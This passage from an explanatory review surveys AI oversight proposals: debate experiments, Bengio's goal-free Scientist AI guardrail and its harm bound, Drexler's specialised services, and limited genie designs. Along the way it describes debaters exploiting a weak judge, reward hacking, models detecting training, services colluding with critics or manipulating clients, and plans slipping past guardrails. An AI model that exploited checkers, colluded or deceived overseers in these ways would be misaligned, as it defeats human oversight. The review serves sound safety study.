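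*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for mistakes when a person questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Users have to supply limits on both rates, and those limits must still hold if the model learns which checks people get wrong.

### Does debate help real judges?

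*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model then judged the answer. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer to the judge without a critic. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers.

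| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right answers as before. This helps because accepting a wrong answer during training teaches the inventor to repeat it.

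Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so later rounds of argument used more computation without making the judge more accurate.

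According to Elasky and colleagues, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in 2025. For a given gap in skill, the weaker overseer succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

People may benefit from debate more than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had a working market in the 1970s. They chose the judges so that roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

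The improvement is real but leaves people only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted combination of several people's votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. On related questions, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without prompting about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. On panels of copies of the same model, a judge that was alone in being right gave in to the others more often than a judge that was alone in being wrong, even when the judge that was right was more confident. On panels of different models, the lone wrong judge gave in more often,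 which supports using checkers with different weaknesses.

In all these tests, the debaters were ready-made models that had not been trained to win before the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds that training. One model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge's verdict provides the reward. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. They also report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker judge in 2026, the debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. An opponent can prevent this only by exposing the trick in a way the same judge understands.

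## A predictor without goals as the checker

The checkers in section 7 were people or ordinary language models, and inventors could exploit their mistakes. A checker with goals of its own would add another danger, because it might pass a harmful plan on purpose. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a checker that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI. It only estimates how probable statements are.

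Researchers could question the Scientist AI directly, or use it as a guardrail for an AI agent. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate passes a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues think people could lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. A chess program has the goal of winning, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal of this kind. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, but it has no goals and affects the world only through its answers.

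### Theories and answers

The design has two parts. The first, a world model, generates causal theories that explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight.

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but an action has a 40% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The right answer is 20%. An ordinary neural network might learn only one of the theories and confidently answer 40% or 0%.

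Nobody can list every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the average. It can train on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo (section 6) became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules.

Most of the data consists of things people have written, which may be false or self-serving. The Scientist AI therefore records a sentence X as "someone wrote X", and treats the truth of X as one possible cause of its having appeared. Other causes might be that the author was mistaken or wanted to sell something. The AI can then learn that people lie and flatter without learning to do so itself. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that the predictor never trains to act in the world. (LawZero is the nonprofit that Bengio founded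 to develop the idea.)

### Does more computing power make it safer?

Training a system harder on a flawed reward can make its behaviour worse (section 4). Bengio and colleagues claim the reverse for the Scientist AI. The single best solution to its training is the set of probabilities that follow from the data and the starting weights. More computing power should bring the network closer to that solution and leave less room for answers chosen to influence anyone.

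This claim describes the limit of perfect computation, and it depends on the data. Even at that limit, the AI would be wrong about a hazard that its data gave it no reason to suspect. With limited computation, it might never find the best theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting it with all the theories that human scientists have proposed, so that it would at least not miss those. They acknowledge that their proposed methods have so far handled only short theories about narrow subjects.

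### A bound on the probability of harm

Averaging the theories' predictions can understate a real danger, because the one theory that predicts a disaster may be correct even if it is considered unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of the theories is correct, but not which one. The safest policy is to use the theory that predicts the most harm, but then a single implausible theory could block every action. The paper compromises by considering only the theories that are still credible.

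To decide which theories are credible, they rank them by their current probability. A theory counts as credible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Now choose an acceptable chance of failure, δ, and make α smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

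true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any credible theory

The proof works because the true theory produces the evidence, which limits how misleading the evidence can be. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as its probability stays above that level, the true theory remains credible, so the highest estimate from any credible theory is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

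Suppose an agent that is painting a car wants to pour paint thinner down a drain. One theory is that the drain leads to a sewer, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. The other is that it leads to somebody's well, in which case the chance is 60%. Each theory starts with a probability of 50%. If δ is 5%, α must be below 0.025, so this example uses 0.02. People first pour harmless dye down the drain and take samples from the well. A sample comes back clean 90% of the time under the sewer theory and 30% of the time under the well theory, so each clean sample triples the odds in favour of the sewer.

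| Clean samples | Probability of the well theory | Average estimate of harm | Highest credible estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

If the guardrail blocks anything above 5%, the agent could pour after three clean samples under averaging, and after four under the cautious rule. If the drain does lead to the well, there is a 2.7% chance that the first three samples are all clean, and a 0.8% chance that the first four are.

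A simpler rule applies when observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. It multiplies each theory's probability by that theory's estimate of the probability of harm, then uses the estimate from the theory with the highest product. Given enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The method makes the demanding assumptions that the true theory is on the list and that the probabilities are exact. Designers also need some idea of the true theory's starting probability to choose α. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.00000005, so some very improbable theories could block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem.

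The records of harm could also be wrong. The theories "harm happened" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data until somebody tampers with the records, so evidence can't distinguish them beforehand. But a small enough α keeps both credible. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and its average payout depends on how many of them match a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The machine explodes if a payout goes above a limit, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games, in each of which the agent got up to 25 pulls.

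They compared the two cautious rules with plain averaging and with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the hidden list. When the threshold for blocking an arm was low, averaging prevented every explosion. At a threshold of 10%, even the cheating guardrail let the machine explode often. An agent that took a 10% risk on every pull would survive 25 pulls only 7% of the time, so a guardrail for an agent that takes thousands of actions would need a very strict threshold for each one.

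With α close to 0, the cautious rule blocked almost everything and the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked too little and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The theorem gives no guarantee here once α exceeds about 0.001 (1 in 1,024), so the guarantee probably applies only where the rule is very restrictive and the agent earns little.

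### Could training create a goal by accident?

The bound assumes an honest predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's main publication of 2026, presents a safety case for the claim that training would produce one. It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers. For example, developers couldn't release two versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often, because a version might achieve that by making the world more predictable.

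The formal condition involves swapping futures that were equally likely at the start. Suppose published forecasts can push some number up or down, and the two directions are mirror images. Training then can't favour a predictor that steers the number towards +10 over one that steers it towards −10. But it could still favour one that steers towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The safety case then limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

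probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false assurances of safety, or very large errors. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number, so the inequality is only as reliable as these estimates. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or hazards that the data doesn't reveal. The safety case sets requirements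 for the step that separates facts from claims but doesn't give a complete method for it.

A forecast can also change the event it is about. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI gives. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. One of its two designs allows only answers from a list believed to be safe. Under the 2025 proposal, people would ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, separate code that people can inspect chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts.

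### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on open models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would make it expensive.

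LawZero's published work is largely theoretical so far. In one experiment it lists, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. They could also learn to tell apart two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. This is useful research on risk, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI.

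LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. It hopes to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the guardrail as a part of the system that withholds any answer it judges too risky. LawZero claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor, but a guardrail that withholds answers or blocks actions can still make the whole system less useful, as it did with the slot machine.

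### Tools and agents

Karnofsky made a related proposal in 2012, in a critique of MIRI, then known as the Singularity Institute. His "tool AI" would work out which action best served a given aim and show the user its reasoning and the alternatives, much as Google Maps suggests a route. An agent would take the action itself. The Scientist AI is more limited than a tool AI, since it estimates probabilities and doesn't recommend anything.

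Yudkowsky replied that year that a route is easy to judge because drivers know what they want from one. A plan for curing a disease, for example, could have far too many consequences to display, so the tool would have to identify the ones its user cares about, as would a genie that previews its plans (section 1). A guardrail partly avoids this problem by estimating the probability of a specific harm, but people still have to define that harm in advance. Bengio and colleagues concede in the safety case that a definition able to withstand hard optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they argue that their own result doesn't need a perfect definition.

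The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a business using a tool will lose to a competitor whose AI acts on its own, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. His economic argument applies equally to specialised services (section 9).

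The 2025 proposal addresses the point about data by suggesting that the Scientist AI can estimate how much an experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and that a second network can learn to propose the most informative experiments. People then decide whether to carry them out. If two equally likely theories predict the same result, an experiment provides no information about which is correct. If they predict opposite results with certainty, it provides one bit of information, which is enough to determine which of the two is correct.

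But this doesn't make people any faster, and the market has so far favoured agents, as Gwern argued it would. In an interview covered by Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged that most leading AI companies are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs. His proposal accommodates that pressure by letting companies keep their agents and add a guardrail, and international rules might be easier to agree on if safer systems offered many of the same benefits. More recently, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he went further and called on companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

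### Dangerous plans from a system that wants nothing

Removing the predictor's goals may not be enough if the danger lies in the plans. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical text predictor with no goals, no memory between questions and only about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

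That program is a crude agent. The model produced it without any wish to create an agent, because it had learned to give effective answers and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. The user in the story sensibly doesn't run the program. In the essay's next scenario, the user does run it, and it grows into a swarm of programs that improve themselves.

The story requires a system that answers requests for the best plan and a person who carries out that plan. A Scientist AI wouldn't propose the program, because it only estimates probabilities. But a user could ask it how likely each of a million plans was to succeed and choose the highest. This choice applies about 20 bits of selection (section 1), all outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 proposal that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing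 it. So the objection is right that a predictor without goals can still be part of a dangerous search.

In November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea from Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who had suggested building systems that state plans but don't carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would be no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. A nanotechnology plan, for example, might include megabytes of atom-placing instructions that no person could check. He thought the AI would be "strategically isomorphic to a rock" if its plans were too weak to have such large effects.

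Rohin Shah agreed that powerful plans are frightening, but thought stating them before acting on them would still help. A plan that caused extinction would have to be so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it led. This raises the level of intelligence at which the system becomes dangerous, perhaps far enough for people to get what they need from it before then. Shah's argument is convincing for plans that people can understand, such as a research programme, but much less so for the megabytes of instructions.

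The proponents of Scientist AI would check plans that people can't follow by asking a second copy of the predictor how likely each plan is to cause harm. This copy, the guardrail, could be as capable as whatever wrote the plan. It would consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule, so it could reject a plan that looked dangerous under only some of them. This is a better check than a person reading the plan. But a planner that searches for plans the guardrail will pass may find ones it passes by mistake, as with any learned checker (section 7). The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 safety case doesn't cover agents built around the predictor.

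## Specialised services in place of one general AI

Bengio would let companies keep their general agents and put a guardrail in front of them. Another option is to build no general agent and give each kind of job to a separate system. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest account of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that can together do whatever a general agent could, including developing new services.

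Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation service takes in text and returns text, and then its task is over. He limits the service's task rather than its knowledge, since it would translate better if it knew a lot of chemistry, history and psychology. Training rewards the system for translating well with little computation, so he expects training to remove any planning for other things as wasted computation.

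When somebody needs a service that doesn't exist yet, a development service builds and tests one. Drexler argues that AI will be able to do this because it can gradually automate every human task, and AI research consists of human tasks. AI could then improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. By 2017 programs were searching for better neural network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Keeping development separate from use also lets people test a finished product thoroughly before they use it.

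### One drug, many systems

Drexler quotes a MIRI paper about a hypothetical superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that medical research consists of thousands of different tasks, and that developers have no good reason to give them all to one system.

Suppose a hospital group wants a pill for high blood pressure that doesn't make patients dizzy. Drexler drew up a scheme for engineering design, which would divide this order roughly as follows:

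| Stage | Who does the work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion | A conversational service and hospital staff | A plain description of the pill they want |
| Specification | A service that turns descriptions into technical terms | Measurable targets and limits on side effects |
| Proposal | Several competing design services | Candidate molecules with simulated results |
| Criticism | Separate services with different training | Likely harms and weak points in the evidence |
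| Decision | Researchers, regulators, doctors and patients | Which molecules to test, approve and take |
| Improvement | A development service | Better design tools for the next order |

The design services can propose molecules but can't order a trial, and the critics gain nothing if a molecule succeeds. Nobody has to define human welfare completely, because people judge the work at several stages, as the law already requires in much of medicine.

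A design service could still try to manipulate those people. To prevent this, Drexler would score advice on what would happen if the client followed it. Suppose plan A has a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of being accepted if described honestly, while plan B has a benefit of 6 and a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises the expected benefit would score A at 4 and B at 5.4, so it would either recommend B or exaggerate A. Exaggerating A until the client is 90% likely to accept it would raise A's score to 9. An adviser scored on the benefit after acceptance would score A at 10 and B at 6, and would gain nothing by exaggerating. This removes one motive to manipulate, but a commercial motive remains. Drexler expects competition to favour advice that people find appealing, much as it favours false news stories that attract attention.

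He also expects senior people to keep the important decisions. Missile defence and high-speed trading require machine-speed reactions, but strategy is slower, and a system that can make an excellent decision can instead offer a list of excellent options for people to choose from. This argument is reasonable for a government planning its nuclear strategy, but weaker for a business's many routine decisions, where Gwern's point about slow human approval applies (section 8).

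### Why the services need not plan together

If every service were superintelligent, the systems that criticise proposals might secretly cooperate with the systems that make them. Drexler argues that this is easy to prevent. Collusion is most likely among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other. Developers can use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, give each only the information its task requires, and start it afresh for every problem. They have practical reasons to do most of this anyway, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

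The number of critics matters because a single honest critic can expose a plot. If each of ten critics independently had a 50% chance of joining the plot, all ten would join about one time in a thousand. If the ten were copies of one model and always made the same choice, the chance of all ten joining would still be 50%.

Drexler considers a worst case in which every superintelligence infers from slight evidence that others like it exist, and all of them conclude that they should cooperate. He answers that systems this clever would also infer that some of the others were different and had the job of catching them, which would make deception risky.

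His argument is sound for systems that really are different. But companies now build many of their products on a few general models, so a designer and its critics may have nearly the same training. They can also fail together without colluding, because language models often make the same mistakes (section 7). Ten critics that all overlook the same toxic effect would let the drug through.

### When the network behaves like an agent

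A network of services might seek power even if no single service does. Drexler accepts that it would show most of the behaviour that theorists expect from power-seeking agents (section 1). Self-driving cars avoid destroying themselves, security software protects other programs from tampering, and successful services earn more resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biologist's word for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. They come from many local incentives, as in an economy, and no part of the network plans them. He thinks it is circular to argue that such a network would turn itself into an agent to gain power, because only something that was already an agent would have that goal.

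He is right that a network can behave this way without a will, but it can also do harm without one, as pollution from an ordinary economy shows. Its owners could also turn it into an agent. In the drug example, people choose which molecules go forward. Suppose the company replaces those people with a service that picks whichever molecules are likely to raise profits, and sends the sales figures back to the design services. Each service still has a bounded task, but the network as a whole now pursues profit over many years. Drexler warns that broad knowledge in the hands of autonomous, profit-maximising corporations could create enormous risks, and says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study.

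He also points out that a network offering every service could build a dangerous general agent for anyone who ordered one, unless something stopped it. He hopes that by then defenders will have superintelligent advice and security systems with far more resources than any new agent. This depends on defenders buying and installing those systems in time.

### Abilities don't come in modules

Yudkowsky had already pointed out in *Limited AGI* (2017) that a general AI has no separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers who want to limit it subject by subject can't set the two at different strengths. Skill in one area often comes from a more general ability that also works elsewhere. Designers would need to understand the system's internal processes before they could tell which abilities can be cleanly separated.

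Drexler can avoid part of this objection because he would build a broad system from separate parts rather than divide up a general one. But he doesn't expect the parts to have sharp boundaries. A module that translates chemistry textbooks would benefit from one trained on mathematics, and he thinks designers should let them share knowledge. His services could therefore contain far more knowledge than their tasks suggest. The objection is strongest against designs that depend on a system lacking certain knowledge.

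The second objection is that work powerful enough to help save the world is dangerous however narrow the method. Yudkowsky raised it in his 2021 discussion with Shah, when they considered Richard Ngo's suggestion that narrow AI systems might help by doing better alignment research than people. He compared the request to asking for "nonwet water", and he makes the same objection to weak pivotal acts (section 1). Ngo replied that he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, and that people are general intelligences who can't destroy the world on their own.

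Yudkowsky then asked what a narrow research assistant would do. If it only reviewed the literature, people could already pay for that, and he doubted that spending $50 million on it would save anyone. If it could write a textbook explaining how to build a safe superintelligence, he thought it would be powerful enough to kill its users. Shah was thinking of something in between, such as a system that is very good at connecting a neural network's internal activity to human concepts. Yudkowsky had similar ideas on his own list, but he expected them to provide better evidence that an AI was planning to kill people, without providing a way to change the AI's plans. Shah answered that developers could use such a system in training to change the AI.

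Much of this disagreement is about whether ability grows smoothly. Shah expects AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, which would leave a useful range in between. Yudkowsky, as Shah understands him, expects a sharper change.

### Specialised and general systems since 2019

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence for specialisation. It solved a problem that had occupied biologists for decades, and it poses no danger outside its subject because it can't act there. According to Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. AlphaFold doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky's argument, though. Its developers could score every prediction because laboratories had already determined many protein structures, whereas alignment researchers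 have no similar set of known answers.

General models have mostly replaced specialised ones in work that people do with language. One chatbot can now translate a letter, write a program and attempt a proof. AlphaProof and its companion program solved four of the six Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024 (section 5), while DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model with further training in proofs, solved five of the six from 2025 (section 7). This comparison is rough because the problems change every year and DeepSeek's model is itself partly specialised.

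Translation, Drexler's own example, had also begun to shift toward broader models before he published. Google trained one translation model on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters (about 278 million) than a model for a single pair. It performed nearly as well as the best single-pair models, and larger multilingual models later did better than those earlier systems.

The 2019 scheme's forecast that separate systems would provide most AI services therefore looks poor for language, programming and mathematics. The scheme has held up better as advice about limiting tasks, since a company can give a general model one translation at a time and keep nothing between requests. But this restricts only how the company uses the model. Anyone with access to the same model could give it a different task, such as writing a fraudulent email, which AlphaFold cannot do whatever its instructions.

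Some designs fall between the two extremes. *Keep the Future Human* suggests spending half of a fixed computing budget on a general model and the other half on training it in a few subjects. The result would have superhuman skill in those subjects and near-human ability elsewhere. The general half may be necessary even for tasks that look narrow. A self-driving car, for example, needs a lot of knowledge about the world to drive safely.

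### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft began talking about specialised AI in November 2025, when its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a new superintelligence team. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that solve particular problems, mostly within one domain, and have real restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman expects these to be easier to control than a system that keeps improving itself across all domains. The Project Syndicate version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), adds that AI must stay subordinate to humanity forever.

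Suleyman's main example is medical. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as challenges, while doctors solved about 20% at best. This result compares the system with doctors, not with a general model. MAI-DxO is also an orchestrator, a program that leads general language models through the steps of a diagnosis, so it is closer to a specialised use of general AI than to a specialised AI. Another of Suleyman's examples, a companion that would help everyone to learn, act and be productive, would span many domains.

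Journalists reported the announcement in two ways. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, wrote that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the announcement as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, also described Microsoft as entering a race. Suleyman rejects the idea of a race, but admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster and that preventing this will require companies and governments to coordinate.

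In January 2026 he argued that containment has to come before alignment, because "you can't steer something you can't control", as NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reported. The team's first models fitted the plan well. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* lists one for transcribing speech, one for generating voices and one for creating images.

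The next releases fitted this approach less well. In June 2026 Microsoft launched seven models, and Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, said that the company was also building a superintelligence lab. According to Jungco (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO*, he called the models, which include one for reasoning and one for coding, building blocks for superintelligence. In the keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), he predicted that the computation behind leading models would rise another thousandfold within a few years. Skill at reasoning and coding is useful in almost every subject, so these models give Microsoft much of what it would need for a general system.

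Suleyman's 2025 essay also promised AI that would support human jobs, not take them away. *AI’s superintelligence gamble*, in the newsletter fasterplease, quotes him telling the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. It complains that nobody asked whether he meant that AI would be able to do the work or that businesses would use it to do the work.

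Microsoft has since published a code of conduct for its models and invited public comment. In an essay on the code, quoted in Tom's Guide's *If this is how AI is developed*, Suleyman says the company will "happily trade some autonomy for control". That promise concerns how freely its systems act. Holding back a profitable model because it was too general would be harder for Microsoft, and more convincing.

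### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants governments rather than companies to make that choice. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three and encourage what he calls tool AI (section 8). An auction bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier than those with one, and would need careful management.

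He proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI.
- Governments would cap both amounts, partly through security features built into AI chips.
- Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits.
- Safety requirements would rise with a system's power and breadth.

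The caps would also change which designs are profitable. *Keep the Future Human* cites comprehensive AI services as one way to build a capable system from limited parts, and concedes that this may take more engineering than training a single enormous network. If the caps made such a network illegal, the modular design would become the practical choice. This is a better answer to commercial pressure than Drexler's hope that developers will find specialised systems more efficient, but it works only if the caps hold in every country that can make or buy enough chips. Aguirre thinks they could, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

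Some governments would worry about losing to a rival that ignored the limits. *Keep the Future Human* replies that a race between the United States and China would only settle which of them superintelligence "gets first", and proposes a national programme to build secure, controllable AI instead. It admits that cures for some diseases would come later, and counts this as a real drawback. But people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent.

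Computation is an imperfect measure of danger. A cap that stopped the next giant language model would still allow a system the size of AlphaFold, and a small system trained to design toxins could be very harmful. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that powerful tools could give a malicious person the equivalent of a team of loyal chemists, and it calls for strict limits on which models developers may release openly. It gives "a clear...maybe" as its answer to whether society can manage tool AI at all.

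Keep the Future Human concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that people could probably turn a very capable general system into an autonomous one fairly easily. It suggests training such systems to plan only a short way ahead, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Keep the Future Human has since announced another essay by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent agents would absorb their makers' power instead of adding to it.

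## An AI kept ignorant of dangerous subjects

Drexler limits an AI's task rather than its knowledge, so he would let a translation service learn any amount of chemistry. Other designs limit the knowledge, because an AI that has never learned how people think should have trouble manipulating them, and one that has never read about pathogens should be of little use to someone planning an attack.

### The behaviourist genie

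Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie that is not allowed to model minds in detail and has only a few approved, simple models of people. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing thoughts. The genie could still understand matter extremely well, and Arbital suggests it might be able to invent nanotechnology.

The restriction is meant to prevent several problems at once:

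- The AI might deceive its programmers. Without a detailed model of them, it would struggle to work out what would persuade them.
- A very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, so an AI could harm somebody just by thinking about them. Arbital calls this mindcrime.
- The AI might imagine a powerful AI elsewhere in the universe and give in to threats it expects that AI to make.
- The AI might redesign its own mind, which would be somewhat harder if it couldn't model that mind well.

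Such a genie would be no use for psychology, teaching or negotiation. It would also have more trouble interpreting orders, because modelling the user is an obvious way to work out what they meant. Arbital calls the restriction very severe, but describes the genie as one of the few limited designs that might be both safer to build and powerful enough for a pivotal act.

To keep an AI ignorant of people, its builders would need a reliable way to detect when it is modelling a person, even indirectly. The price of copper depends on what miners, builders and speculators expect, so a good model of copper prices is partly a model of people. Arbital's alternative is an AI that can't rewrite itself and needs human approval for each new subject. If it proposed one subject a second, its supervisors would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

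In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano says the idea isn't worth working on yet because it is so unlikely to matter. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless the world was very well coordinated and every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier, because if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way.

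This argument is convincing for an AI with harmful goals, which could do plenty of damage with chemistry alone. It is less convincing when the danger comes from the user, because an AI that knows nothing about pathogens can't teach anyone about them, whatever its goals are.

### One subject at a time

Yudkowsky's fictional list of principles for a limited AI (section 6) includes one called domaining. The AI learns only what its task requires, and most of its searches stay within one subject. When it is designing a tool for moving molecules, it shouldn't be thinking about its operators. The principle is meant to prevent plans that combine subjects, such as a design chosen partly because the operators will trust it. Unlike STEM AI, described below, this AI may know something about people, as long as it doesn't use that knowledge in its engineering.

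Work that combines subjects would suffer most. Designing a good pill for high blood pressure takes chemistry, physiology and some idea of whether patients will remember to take it. Separate searches could pass their results to each other, but none could weigh a chemical advantage against a practical one. As Yudkowsky points out, abilities don't come in separate modules (section 9), so it is unclear how anyone would enforce the boundaries between subjects inside a single neural network.

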